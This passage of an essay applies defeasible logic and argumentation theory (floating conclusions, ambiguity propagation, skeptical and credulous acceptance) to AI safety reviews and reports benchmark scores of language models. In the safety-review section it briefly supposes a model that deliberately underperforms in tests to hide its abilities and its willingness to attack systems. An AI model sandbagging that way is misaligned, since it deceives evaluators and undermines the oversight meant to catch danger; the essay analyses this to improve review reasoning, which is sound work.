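| z | Wrong checksum, so tampering, so unsafe | b, c |

Arguments a and b attack each other, as do c and z. Argument b also attacks z, because z depends on the claim that tampering occurred. If no default outranks another, a skeptical reasoner accepts neither a nor b. The reasoner can't accept z either, because z is a with one more step. But z is the only argument against c, so whether the reasoner concludes that the file is safe depends on whether z still counts against c when it isn't accepted.

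Logicians call z a zombie argument because it is dead as a reason for belief but may still be able to stop c. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta argued in 1991 that such arguments can still stop others. Formalisms that allow this are called "ambiguity-propagating" because they let the doubt about tampering spread to the file's safety. "Ambiguity-blocking" formalisms prevent this spread.

Intersecting the extensions propagates the ambiguity about tampering. The graph has three preferred extensions, {a, c}, {a, z} and {b, c}. The skeptical rule does not accept c, the argument that the file is safe, because c is missing from the second. The grounded extension does not support safety either, because every argument has an attacker and the extension is therefore empty. An ambiguity-blocking reasoner first considers whether there was tampering and reaches no conclusion. This leaves z without support,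 so nothing opposes c and the reasoner concludes that the file is safe. The skeptical reasoner that Touretzky and colleagues described in 1987 treated Nixon's pacifism the same way.

Ranking default 5 above default 4, so that evidence of tampering outweighs evidence of testing, doesn't repair the blocking approach. The blocking reasoner never accepts that there was tampering, so it never applies default 5. With the same ranking, the propagating reasoner is left with two views, one on which the file is unsafe and one on which it is safe, so it still withholds judgment.

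Propagation is more cautious in the sense that it accepts less. It seems clearly better for an agent that installs only what it accepts as safe, since a blocking agent would install a file that someone may well have tampered with. But if the agent installs everything it does not accept as unsafe, it installs the file under either approach. Propagation can even lead an agent to miss a danger. For example, a disputed claim that the file will run in a sealed test environment could keep the agent from accepting an otherwise uncontested conclusion that running it is dangerous.

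### Manufactured views

Anyone with a stake in the outcome has a reason to supply extra views. Suppose a regulator must accept the claim "releasing this is safe" before a company can release a system.

Under the credulous rule, the company needs only one respectable review in its favor, so it could commission many and submit the best. As in the unilateralist's curse, the chance of a mistaken approval rises with the number of reviewers. If the system is unsafe and each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of approving it by mistake, 20 reviews give the company an 88% chance of at least one approval, even if all the reviewers are honest.

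Under the skeptical rule, a competitor that wants to delay the release needs only one respectable review against it. Such a veto can take very little effort. In an example from the encyclopedia, a reasoner pools statements from several sources and treats each largest consistent selection of them as a view. The pool contains "p and q", "not p, but q", and s. There are two such selections, and both include s, so s is uncontroversial. If a new source adds "not s", even without giving any evidence, the number of selections doubles to four, and only two of them include s.

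Ambiguity propagation makes a veto even easier, because an objector can block a conclusion just by casting doubt on one of its premises.

Under the skeptical rule, a single reasonable objection blocks the release of an AI system, however many favorable reviews there are. A company facing a skeptical regulator therefore has to get the objection excluded. It may question the objector's competence or argue that the objection is too improbable to count. Opponents of the release have the same incentive to exclude a favorable review under the credulous rule, since one is enough to permit the release and more objections can't change that. The argument then moves from the system's safety to the criteria for which views count as reasonable, and whoever controls those criteria has much of the power over the outcome.

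Choosing the reviewers before anyone knows their verdicts would prevent some of this, as would requiring the company to disclose every review it commissions. A regulator who sees one approval and 19 rejections will draw a different conclusion than a regulator who sees only the approval. Requiring several supporting views also makes this harder, but only if the views are independent. One person with a language model can produce a hundred differently worded reviews in an afternoon, and a regulator who compares only the texts may not realize they came from the same source.

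### The cost of checking every view

Even when the set of views is fixed, working out what they jointly support can be hard. A single extension can be enough to establish credulous acceptance or rule out skeptical acceptance, but there may be exponentially many to search.

Computer scientists classify such problems by their difficulty in the worst case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof of a "yes", and coNP is the class for which it can quickly check a proof of a "no". Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are a similar pair one level up, and most researchers believe they are strictly harder than NP and coNP. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class.

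| Setting | Credulous acceptance | Skeptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reiter's default logic, propositional sentences | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same, with only simple statements and their negations in the rules | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Dung's preferred extensions | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Dung's grounded extension | Quick (polynomial time) | The same, as there is only one extension |

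Georg Gottlob proved the results in the first row in 1992. In the third row, the skeptical problem is harder than the credulous one. Accepting an argument credulously only requires finding an admissible set that contains it, because every admissible set can be expanded into a preferred extension. Rejecting an argument skeptically requires finding an admissible set without it and also confirming that no larger admissible set contains that set. The grounded extension is the most cautious standard in the table and the only one that a known method can always compute quickly.

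Xiu and Liu (2025), in *MultiLogicNMR(er)*, tested whether language models can do this reasoning in English. A program generated random facts and defaults, such as a rule that anyone who is not gorgeous is grieving unless they are huge. The problems had about 12 facts and 10 defaults on average, and between one and five extensions. An exact solver found the extensions and labeled each question true, false or unknown under one of the two acceptance rules. The three labels were about equally common, so guessing would score around 33%.

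| Who or what answered | Skeptical | Credulous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, with examples in the prompt | 52.6% | 52.6% |
| o3-mini, with examples in the prompt | 51.9% | 67.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, after training on similar problems | 76.5% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, inside a step-by-step search procedure | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| Three computer science graduate students | 89.3% | 95.4% |

Xiu and Liu removed from the credulous problems every case where one extension supported a statement and another supported its negation. The credulous scores therefore don't cover the hardest kind of conflict, such as the Nixon diamond.

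Among the skeptical problems, models had the most trouble with those whose correct answer was "unknown". GPT-4o mini got only 116 of 500 right. Xiu and Liu suggest that models struggle to find all the extensions, which would be dangerous in a cautious system. A model that overlooks an extension effectively removes a view, so it may treat a disputed claim as unanimous.

Their search procedure addresses this by keeping two lists, one of statements that must be true and one of statements that might be. It repeatedly adds to the first and removes from the second until the lists match, which yields an extension. If it gets stuck, it picks an undecided statement and explores both possibilities. It makes 100 to 200 model calls per problem. It also depends on plain wording. After another model rewrote the problems in more varied English, Gemma's skeptical score inside the procedure fell from 82.0%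 to 55.8%. Increasing the number of extensions to between 6 and 16 made little difference. All the models are from 2025 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best systems can do in late 2026.

### Language models as judges of safety proposals

Deciding which views belong in the set is a different skill from reasoning about a given set, and leading models have done poorly on one test of the first skill. *TASTE* consists of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, filtered for confidence and score difference. A model has to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with those preferences 77% of the time. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models' scores started at about 41%, and none was clearly distinguishable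 from chance.

Some of the errors had little to do with the merits of the proposals. Swapping the order in which a model saw the two proposals changed its stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they had seen the researchers' instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it matched only about a quarter of the other 18. Thinking for longer raised its overall match rate from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

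Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general benchmarks for AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by roughly 10 percentage points either way, so the benchmark can't reliably rank models with similar scores. A commenter on the online version of *TASTE* objected that the comparison was unfair to both sides because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 could not search the web. The labels record what experts prefer, which may not turn out to be good research.

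Outside AI safety, too, Evans found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with scientists' ratings of research ideas in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. But a fairly small model trained on the scientists' ratings beat the leading models by up to 27% and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and had them design experiments, which a separate AI agent coded and ran. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time of the best human expert to reach the same score. The models in *TasteVal* could see the results of one experiment before designing the next, whereas in *TASTE* they had to judge proposals that nobody had yet carried out. A panel deciding whether an untested safety objection is reasonable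 usually has to judge without results, as the models did in *TASTE*.

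## When all views agree for incompatible reasons

Reviewers can all reach the same verdict for reasons that contradict one another. David Makinson and Karl Schlechta coined the term "floating conclusion" for such a verdict, which every view supports although no single argument for it belongs to every view. Skeptical acceptance, as defined so far, includes floating conclusions because it depends only on what the views conclude. Logicians have disagreed since the late 1980s about whether it should include them.

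### Intersecting the arguments or the conclusions

The standard example comes from the AI researcher Matthew Ginsberg and extends the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally doves, who think military force is never appropriate. Republicans are normally hawks, who think any provocation justifies it. Nobody can be both a dove and a hawk, but either one is politically extreme. Is Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, politically extreme?

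To show that "skeptical" has two possible answers here, Horty treats each extension as a set of arguments instead of a set of statements:

- Φ₁ contains the two facts about Nixon, plus "Quaker, so dove", "Quaker, so dove, so not a hawk" and "Quaker, so dove, so extreme".
- Φ₂ contains the same two facts, plus "Republican, so hawk", "Republican, so hawk, so not a dove" and "Republican, so hawk, so extreme".

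Let \*Φ stand for the conclusions of the arguments in Φ. A skeptical reasoner can then do either of two things:

- **Intersect the arguments, \*(Φ₁ ∩ Φ₂).** Keep only the arguments that belong to every extension, then accept their conclusions. The extensions share nothing but the two facts, so the reasoner learns nothing new about Nixon.
- **Intersect the conclusions, \*Φ₁ ∩ \*Φ₂.** Work out what each extension concludes, then accept whatever they all conclude. The reasoner accepts the two facts and also that Nixon is extreme.

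The second method accepts everything the first does, because an argument that belongs to every extension puts its conclusion in every extension too. The only other conclusions it accepts are the floating ones. The original Nixon diamond has no floating conclusions, so the two methods give the same result there.

The same split appears in the earlier example of pooled statements, where one source says "p and q" and another says "not p, but q". Both consistent selections imply q, but from different statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls q an "inevitable" consequence but not a "free" one, because a free consequence must follow from the statements that every selection shares.

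According to Horty, Ginsberg raised the example in 1987, after a conference talk on a theory that built a single set of acceptable arguments. That set couldn't consistently include both arguments that Nixon is extreme. Including just one would be arbitrary, and including neither would lose the conclusion that he is extreme, which Ginsberg thought obviously correct. The problem affects direct skepticism in general. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) explains that a directly skeptical system accepts a claim only if some rule supports it and the system accepts that rule's conditions. Such a system never accepts "Nixon is a dove" or "Nixon is a hawk", so it can't conclude "Nixon is extreme".

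### The yacht

Horty thinks a skeptic may reasonably reject floating conclusions, and argues for this with a story. A man's parents have half a million dollars each, and both will certainly die within a month. He wants a yacht that someone else will buy unless he puts down a large deposit now. The balance is due in six weeks, and he can pay it only if he inherits at least half a million dollars. If he can't pay, he loses the deposit.

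The buyer writes to his brother and sister, neither of whom is known to have ever been mistaken or deceived anyone. His brother replies that he will inherit their father's money and the buyer will inherit their mother's. His sister replies that she will inherit their mother's money and the buyer will inherit their father's. The buyer can't find out more, because the wills are sealed, his siblings are trekking in the Andes and his parents are in a coma.

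Let F mean that the buyer inherits his father's money and M that he inherits his mother's. The brother asserts ¬F ∧ M, and the sister asserts F ∧ ¬M. One default supports believing the brother, and another supports believing the sister. Because the letters contradict each other, the defaults produce two extensions, one in which the brother is right and one in which the sister is. Both contain "F or M", which is all the buyer needs to know. He should pay the deposit if he intersects the conclusions, but if he intersects the arguments, he learns only what his siblings wrote and should keep his money.

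But the two extensions don't cover every possibility.

| Father's money goes to | Mother's money goes to | Whose letter is correct | The buyer inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brother | Buyer | The brother's | $500,000 |
| Buyer | Sister | The sister's | $500,000 |
| Buyer | Buyer | Neither | $1,000,000 |
| Brother | Sister | Neither | Nothing |

In the last row, the brother is right about their father's money and the sister is right about their mother's. Each letter is half true, and the buyer loses his deposit.

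Horty's argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The brother's letter alone would justify paying the deposit. He might be wrong, but so might a bank officer who says that a payment has arrived, and nobody could get by without trusting such sources.
2. The sister's letter can reasonably lower the buyer's confidence that he will inherit, because each letter now undermines the other and no unopposed reason is left.
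3. A claim is therefore less secure as a floating conclusion than it is when all the views share an argument for it.
4. A skeptical reasoner may set a standard that shared arguments meet and floating conclusions don't.
5. It is therefore coherent for a skeptic to reject floating conclusions, and a logic that leaves them out isn't necessarily defective.

Horty reports that most people who heard the story distrusted the conclusion that the buyer will inherit, though this was not a formal survey.

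He also suggests why floating conclusions seem convincing. They resemble a valid argument in classical logic, in which B implies A, C implies A, and either B or C is true, so A is true. With a floating conclusion, both extensions support A, but the argument lacks the premise that one of them is correct. A skeptic who declines to side with any particular view has no obvious reason to assume that one of them is right.

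A military example has the same structure. One spy reports that the enemy's main force is retreating through the mountains and a diversionary group is moving along the river. Another reports that the main force is along the river and the diversion is in the mountains. Both conclude that only a skeleton force still holds the enemy's position, so an attack looks safe. But the enemy may have sent out two diversions and kept its main force where it was.

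### Whether the second letter should lower confidence

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and a simple calculation shows what that step depends on. Suppose that the four outcomes in the table were equally likely before any letter arrived, and that each sibling describes the correct outcome 99% of the time and is otherwise equally likely to describe any of the other three. After the brother's letter, the chance that the buyer inherits nothing is 0.33%.

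If the siblings make their mistakes independently, the sister's letter cuts that chance to 0.17%. Because the two letters contradict each other, at least one must be mistaken, but inheriting nothing would require both to be. The buyer should therefore be slightly *more* confident than before, so step 2 is wrong.

We can also allow a 1% chance that something has made both letters worthless, such as the parents telling each child a different story. In that case, each letter is equally likely to describe any of the four outcomes, whatever the truth is. With the brother's letter alone, the chance of inheriting nothing is 0.58%. Adding the sister's letter raises it to 7%, because contradictory letters are about 38 times as likely when both are worthless as when they aren't, so the chance that they are worthless rises from 1% to 28%.

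Making the siblings more accurate in the normal case makes this worse. If they err only when the letters are worthless, the contradiction proves that they are, and the chance of inheriting nothing returns to the original 25%. So step 2 holds when the conflict is a sign of a shared fault, but it can fail when the sources err independently.

### Defenders of floating conclusions

Schlechta and Makinson (1992) defended the second method in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, before the yacht story appeared. They constructed a network of defaults in which every extension reaches the same conclusion by a different route. They inferred that what a network supports should depend on the conclusions its extensions share, not on shared lines of reasoning. They also cited Schlechta's proof that, under weak conditions, no direct method with a fixed, finite number of truth values can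 always match the intersection of extensions. Such a method can't keep track of which earlier choice each line of reasoning depended on.

That proof counts against direct skepticism only if intersecting the conclusions is the right goal, which Horty questions. Ginsberg's position, like Makinson and Schlechta's, conflicts with step 5. It depends on the premise that one of the extensions is correct, which Horty says people generally assume without argument. He doubts this premise even for Ginsberg's own example, since someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican might combine the two outlooks and end up a moderate.

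Another response keeps the second method but describes the letters differently. If each letter contains two separate claims, one about each parent's money, there are four extensions, one for each row of the table. In one of them the buyer inherits nothing, so "F or M" no longer belongs to every extension. Horty calls this "wishful formalization" because it tailors the inputs to the answer someone already wants.

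Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, agrees that the commander shouldn't attack, but denies that the example counts against floating conclusions in general. In his view, people who hesitate are using an unstated background rule that if two witnesses contradict each other, neither is credible. Adding this rule to the theory blocks both spies' reports. No view then supports the claim that the enemy has left, so the claim isn't a floating conclusion. Prakken therefore accepts step 2 for the spies but rejects the general lesson in steps 3 to 5. Further information can defeat any defeasible inference, so an example that depends on unstated extra information doesn't show that the inference is bad.

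He supports this with a case in which the background rule doesn't apply. Brygt Rykkje was born in Holland, so he is probably Dutch, but he has a Norwegian name, so he is probably Norwegian. Either way, he probably likes ice skating. The two defaults are statistical regularities, and conflicting about one man doesn't make either less reliable. Similarly, if two interpretations of a law both make a defendant liable, the judge needn't choose between them.

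In his later lecture slides, *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, Horty accepts the conclusion about ice skating but leaves open how to tell the good cases from the bad ones. His remaining disagreement with Prakken is mainly about where that distinction belongs. Horty is willing to let the logic reject floating conclusions, while Prakken wants to keep them and put the relevant facts about sources into the theory. Prakken's approach, too, risks becoming wishful formalization unless general principles, such as his rule about witnesses, determine which background rules to add.

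### When both grounds can be false

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, looked for such principles by comparing ten examples, including these eight.

| Conflicting grounds | Shared conclusion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brygt is Dutch; he is Norwegian | He likes ice skating | Accept |
| Mary lives in Toronto, like her spouse; she lives in Vancouver, where she works | She lives in one of the two | Accept: they are too far apart for her to live in between |
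| Carol lives in College Park, like her spouse; she lives in Alexandria, where she works | She lives in one of the two | Reject: she may live between them, in Washington |
| A cup is red; it is yellow | Its color has a longer wavelength than blue | Accept: this holds even if the cup is orange |
| A cup is red; it is yellow | It is a primary color | Reject: the cup may be orange |
| Nixon is a dove; he is a hawk | He is politically extreme | Reject: he may be a moderate |
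| Peter killed the victim with a knife; he did it with a gun | Peter killed the victim | Reject: the witnesses discredit each other |
| The buyer inherits from his mother only; he inherits from his father only | He inherits half a million dollars | Reject: the siblings discredit each other |

The verdicts are intuitions. Schuster and colleagues checked them by asking other people, mostly academics, and expect the Nixon verdict to be the most controversial.

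They propose accepting a floating conclusion by default and rejecting it in two situations. In the first, the conclusion doesn't follow from a plausible compromise between the conflicting grounds. In the second, the conflict damages the credibility of the sources as a whole. In both situations, the two grounds may both be false. Logicians call claims contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, such as "the cup is red" and "the cup is yellow".

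This position accepts step 2 for the yacht but denies that step 3 holds in general, since some floating conclusions are as secure as anyone could want. Schuster and two coauthors, one of them Prakken, also criticize Prakken's earlier reply. A hidden rule can explain why people reject the conclusion about Carol, but it doesn't explain why the same defaults need an extra rule for Carol and not for Mary.

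Even when one of the grounds must be true, people may disagree about whether the shared conclusion is enough to act on. Suppose the police find stolen jewelry in a man's car, and he clearly either stole it or bought it from the thief, both of which are crimes. According to Schuster and colleagues, a German court can convict him of the lesser offense, while a Dutch court can't convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

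### One reviewer says it can't, the other says it wouldn't

A safety review can have the same structure as the yacht case. Suppose a company asks two reviewers whether an AI model it wants to release will break into other computer systems, and both call the model safe. The first reviewer saw the model attack a series of practice targets and fail every time, so she concludes that it would try to break into systems but lacks the skill. The second saw it solve equally hard security problems in another setting but decline every request to attack a real system, so he concludes that it has the skill but wouldn't use it that way.

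| Able to break in | Willing to break in | Who believes this | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | First reviewer | Yes |
| Yes | No | Second reviewer | Yes |
| No | No | Neither | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | No |

If the company accepts the conclusions that all the views share, it accepts that the model is safe. If it accepts only what follows from arguments that all the views share, it accepts the test results but reaches no conclusion about safety, and it uses its fallback to decide whether to release the model.

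The dangerous possibility in the last row is that the second reviewer is right about the model's ability and the first is right about its willingness. Each reviewer's evidence against the other therefore makes the model look more dangerous. His evidence that the model has the skills defeats her reason for calling it safe, and her evidence that it attacks when given the chance defeats his.

How much this matters depends on whether one of the reviewers has to be right. If the company assumes so, it will estimate the risk at zero, however it divides its trust between them. If it treats ability and willingness as separate, independent questions and gives each a 50% chance, it will estimate the risk at 25%. Horty might object to splitting the yacht letters into separate claims merely to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, but the company has a better reason to split the reports, because different tests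 measure ability and willingness.

The company should also find out why the reviewers disagree. If the first tested an older, weaker version of the model, her report is out of date. The conflict then doesn't discredit the second reviewer, but his report is the only evidence that the model is safe. If both tested the same version, the model's behavior changes from one test to another, and perhaps neither test predicts what it will do after release.

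A manager who receives only two verdicts of "safe" sees none of this. Horty notices a similar limit in default logic, where extensions contain statements without the arguments for them, so a reasoner cannot filter out floating conclusions. *Suspension of Judgment in Artificial Intelligence* (Schuster 2024) proposes changes that would let more AI systems suspend judgment when information is uncertain or conflicting. But an automated reviewer that reads only the verdicts would find no conflict here, and so no reason to suspend judgment.

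### Two reasons that can both be true

Agreement is worth much more when the reasons are compatible. Suppose the first reviewer finds that the model can't break into other systems, the second finds that it wouldn't, and neither takes a position on the other's claim. Both can be right, so a single extension contains both arguments, and both versions of skepticism accept that the model is safe.

The second reason now works as a backup. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, there is a 1% chance that both are wrong, and the model is dangerous only in that case. When the reviewers contradicted each other, at least one had to be wrong, so the company had at most one sound reason.

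Even compatible reasons can be wrong together if they share a cause of error. For example, a model that deliberately underperforms in tests might hide both its abilities and its willingness to use them, which would mislead both a reviewer who thinks it can't cause harm and one who thinks it won't. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a shared cause like this accounts for half of that, the chance that both are wrong is about 5%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

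A summary that lists only two experts' verdicts of "safe" looks the same whether their reasons support or contradict each other. The company can find out which by asking each expert whether they accept the other's reason.

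## Strict about facts, permissive about options: choosing when views conflict

Asking experts for their reasons doesn't always settle a disagreement, and someone may have to act before it is settled. In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken proposes reasoning skeptically about what is true and credulously about what to do. Most earlier systems that combined these two kinds of reasoning applied a single rule to both.

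### John and the disputed train

Prakken's example is John, a university lecturer who wants to finish a paper on Friday but has promised to give a talk that day in a remote town called Faraway. He can get there by car or bus, but he can't write while driving, and writing on a bus makes him sick. So he can't do both, and he has no reason to prefer one to the other. It seems rational for him just to pick one.

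His friend Bob then tells him about a railway line to Faraway. John could work on the train, so he could give the talk and finish the paper too. But another friend, Mary, warns him that a strike will stop all the trains on Friday. Bob doesn't believe it, and John has no reason to trust one friend more than the other.

If John were credulous about everything, he could set off for the station because one friend thinks the trains will run. If he were skeptical about everything, he would choose neither the paper nor the talk, because his reasons don't all favor either one. The proposed rule has two steps:

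1. Keep only the options whose factual support is skeptically accepted.
2. Choose freely among them.

The first step rules out the train because taking it depends on a disputed fact. John may stay at home and write, or he may give the talk and travel by car or bus. The second step amounts to what logicians call choice, since John adopts one option in full.

The formal version uses Dung's graphs of arguments and attacks. It divides the arguments into epistemic ones, which are about what is true, and practical ones, which are about what to do. It then finds the options as follows:

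- Compute the grounded extension of the whole graph.
- Remove every argument that an epistemic argument attacks, unless the grounded extension attacks that epistemic argument in turn.
- Find the preferred extensions of what is left. Each is an option that the agent may choose.

Bob's and Mary's arguments about the strike attack each other, and neither is in the grounded extension. Each therefore removes the other, and Mary's also removes the argument for taking the train. Three preferred extensions remain, one for writing at home, one for driving to the talk and one for taking the bus.

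With the grounded extension, the first step also rejects floating conclusions. Suppose two more friends contradict Mary. One has heard that the union called the strike off, and the other that the union moved it to Saturday. Both conclude that the trains will run on Friday, but John still can't count on that.

Practical arguments can never attack epistemic ones in this system, so John's wish to finish his paper doesn't count as evidence that the trains will run. The computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon suggested a counterexample: someone who knows that John tends to achieve his goals could infer from his goal that he will finish the paper. Prakken answers that this inference starts from the observer's belief that John has the goal, which is a belief about a fact.

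### Why the two steps have to interleave

Prakken's system starts from a proposed action and examines a fact only when the action depends on it and someone challenges it. Settling every factual question before choosing an action would be simpler, but Prakken rejects this because an agent's goals often determine which facts matter. John, for example, has no reason to wonder about Friday's trains unless he is thinking of going to Faraway.

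The system tests a proposal through a debate with different rules for actions and facts. If John proposes the bus and an opponent suggests driving instead, John can defend the bus just by proposing it again, because he doesn't have to show that it is better. If he proposes the train and the opponent cites Mary's warning, he can reply that Bob doesn't believe it. But the opponent can then cite Mary again, and John loses because he can't cite Bob a second time and has no other reply.

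The burden of proof can also shift to the opponent. Suppose John proposes driving, and the opponent replies that the train would be better because John could work on it. John can cite Mary's warning of a strike, and the opponent then has to establish that there won't be one. A disputed fact therefore can't be used to support an option or to reject a rival one.

### When the disputed option would be the best one

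Baroni and Giacomin's *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* compares this rule with a more skeptical one that builds on a 2012 proposal by Tjitze Rienstra and colleagues. In their version of the example, John has to give the talk and is choosing between the train, the car and a crowded bus. The train would be best because he could work on board.

Prakken's rule removes the train and lets John choose between the car and the bus. The more skeptical rule keeps the train in the graph and labels it undecided. The argument for the train attacks the arguments for the car and the bus, so these become undecided too. John then has no option he may choose. If the train is as crowded as the bus, and so no better than the other options, both rules let him take the car or the bus.

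Baroni and Giacomin admit that leaving everything undecided may seem undesirable, but argue that dropping the train would ignore an alternative John strictly prefers. This is another case of ambiguity propagation, in which doubt about the strike spreads to the car. Staying undecided makes sense if John still has time to phone the railway company, because it stops him from settling for the car too early. But if he has to leave now, staying undecided will make him miss his talk because of a train that may not be running.

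The more skeptical rule also makes John's decision depend on an option he never accepts. Before Bob mentioned the railway, John could choose the car or the bus. Afterwards he can choose neither, although nothing about the car or the bus has changed. *Abstract Argumentation and the Rational Man* (Kampik and Nieves, 2019) shows that most standard ways of evaluating Dung's graphs can behave like this. In its example, argument a attacks b, so the agent accepts a. Someone then adds an argument c, which attacks a and is attacked by b. The three now form a cycle, and many methods accept none of them. Kampik and Nieves warn that one agent could manipulate another by introducing an argument that the other will reject.

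### Tied evidence and tied reasons

Prakken treats facts and actions differently because a conflict about facts has a true answer. It is rational to look for that answer, as John could by phoning the railway company, or an AI model by asking its user. A conflict between actions has "no counterpart of truth", so an arbitrary choice can be rational.

Philosophers have made a similar claim about ties. Gilbert Harman observed in 1995 that someone with equal evidence for and against a claim should suspend judgment, whereas someone with equal reason to do either of two things may do either. Selim Berker later called the first case prohibitive balancing and the second permissive balancing.

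Dan Baras, in *Epistemic vs Practical Balancing of Reasons*, accepts the point about evidence but gives counterexamples to the point about action. Suppose a lecturer has ten hours a week to divide between family and preparing lectures. If the family's claim to attention and the students' claim to good lectures are equally strong, it would often be wrong to give all ten hours to one of them, and the lecturer should compromise. The case is different if one billionaire offers $1,000 for spending exactly three hours with family and another offers $1,000 for exactly seven. Then the lecturer may pick either, and compromising on five hours would earn nothing.

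Baras explains the difference by what the reasons favor. Each billionaire's offer favors one particular act, while the family and the students give the lecturer reasons to move in one direction or the other. On this account, evidence always works in the second way, by raising or lowering confidence in a claim, so equal evidence on both sides leaves a person's confidence in the middle.

One could object that the lecturer's reasons aren't tied, because splitting the time does the most good. If every hour with the family were worth the same as every hour of preparation, any split would be equally good and the lecturer wouldn't have to compromise. Baras replies that the same objection applies to belief. If suspending judgment has some advantage over believing either side, the case isn't a tie, and if it has none, it is unclear why anyone must suspend judgment. Either way, the contrast between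 belief and action is less sharp than Harman and Berker thought.

Prakken's second step still works in John's case despite this criticism, because half a paper and half a talk are worth little. When a compromise is possible, though, the agent should include it among the options and judge it by its likely results.

The rule also requires someone to decide which conflicts are about facts. In the earlier malware example, if the two assessments differ on whether the user defends a network, the dispute is factual and the option of answering fails the first step. If they give the same likelihood that the user is an attacker but differ on whether helping defenders is worth that risk, the conflict is about what to do, and the model may give either response.

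### Conflicting obligations

Obligations can conflict in the same way. Suppose John has promised two friends that he will help each of them move house, and both are moving at the same time. Treating each promise as a default gives two extensions, one in which he helps the first friend and one in which he helps the second. Horty has considered two readings of what John ought to do:

- **Credulous:** John ought to do whatever some extension supports. He ought to help the first friend and he ought to help the second, but it doesn't follow that he ought to help both.
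- **Skeptical:** John ought to do only what every extension supports. He ought to help one friend or the other, but there isn't a particular friend he ought to help.

Horty calls it "crazy" to believe both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he isn't just because each claim appears in some extension, but he treats conflicting obligations as a workable idea. Thomason (2012), reviewing Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults* under the same title, finds both the credulous and skeptical readings of obligation viable and thinks the book convincingly answers the arguments against moral conflicts. The credulous reading can explain why John owes an apology to the friend he lets down, while the skeptical reading gives him only obligations he can meet.

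The obligation to help one friend or the other is a floating conclusion, because each promise supports it in a different way. If John followed the policy that protected the yacht buyer from an unreliable inference, and rejected all floating conclusions, he would have no obligation to help either friend and could spend the day at home.

Thomason doubts that either reading is enough for an agent that has to plan. An intention has to be specific, and what several plans have in common is unlikely to be a plan. John's plans for reaching Faraway by car and by bus might share only an early start and an afternoon talk, with nothing to connect them. Combining the plans wouldn't work either, since he can't drive and take the bus at the same time. He has to adopt one plan, and because some may be better than others, he needs reasons for choosing between them.

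### When every option depends on a disputed fact

Bench-Capon's main objection to Prakken's rule is that it may leave an agent with nothing it can rationally do. Suppose John's friends also disagree about whether a flood has closed the only road to Faraway. The car and the bus then fail the first step along with the train.

John can still stay at home and write, because that doesn't depend on the road or the railway. A hospital may have no such option. For the patient who may have sepsis, treatment and discharge both depend on the disputed diagnosis, so the rule removes both and the hospital again needs a fallback. The rule favors options that depend on few disputed facts, and these may not be the least harmful.

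Prakken considers two ways around the objection. One is to show the user every credulously acceptable argument and let them decide which to act on. He thinks this may work best in some contexts but hides the difference between not knowing a fact and not having settled on a goal.

The other is to calculate expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the paper and the talk are worth 10 each to John. If he goes to the station and finds no trains, he will miss the talk and lose much of his writing time, which leaves him with 4. If q is the probability that the trains run, taking the train is worth 20q + 4(1 − q), which is more than the 10 he would get by staying at home when q is above 37.5%. If John trusts his friends equally and sets q at 50%, the train is worth 12 and he should take it, although the two-step rule forbids it.

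Prakken accepts that this may be sound when John can put numbers on everything. But John will often have to work out whether there will be a train, and a single probability doesn't show that reasoning. People also often have only partial information about how likely an outcome is or how much they value it. Prakken concludes that the best method depends on the context. He recommends his own for legal reasoning, where a party has to prove the facts but the proven facts may support more than one legal outcome.

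### Choosing with a set of probabilities

John can use a range of probabilities instead of a single number or no numbers at all. Two friends who contradict each other don't clearly justify a probability of exactly 50%, so he might say only that it is between 25% and 75%, which makes the train worth between 8 and 16. The train is better than staying at home at some of these probabilities and worse at others.

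Decision theorists call a set of probability assignments like this a credal set. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) explains that an agent with such a set can't simply maximize expected utility, because an option's expected utility may differ from one assignment to another. The agent needs a further rule, and several proposed rules resemble skeptical or credulous acceptance. In what follows, E_p(d) is the expected utility of option d under probability assignment p.

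- **Best on every probability:** d passes if, for every p, no other option has a higher expected utility. This is skeptical acceptance of the claim "d is best".
- **E-admissibility:** d passes if there is at least one p for which no other option has a higher expected utility. This is credulous acceptance of the same claim. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed the rule in the 1970s.
- **Maximality:** d passes unless some single option e has E_p(e) > E_p(d) for every p. The statistician Peter Walley is its best-known proponent.
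- **Gamma-maximin:** d passes if its lowest expected utility is at least as high as that of every other option. Gamma stands for the set of probabilities. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a well-known foundation, and researchers have since designed cautious AI agents around similar worst-case rules.

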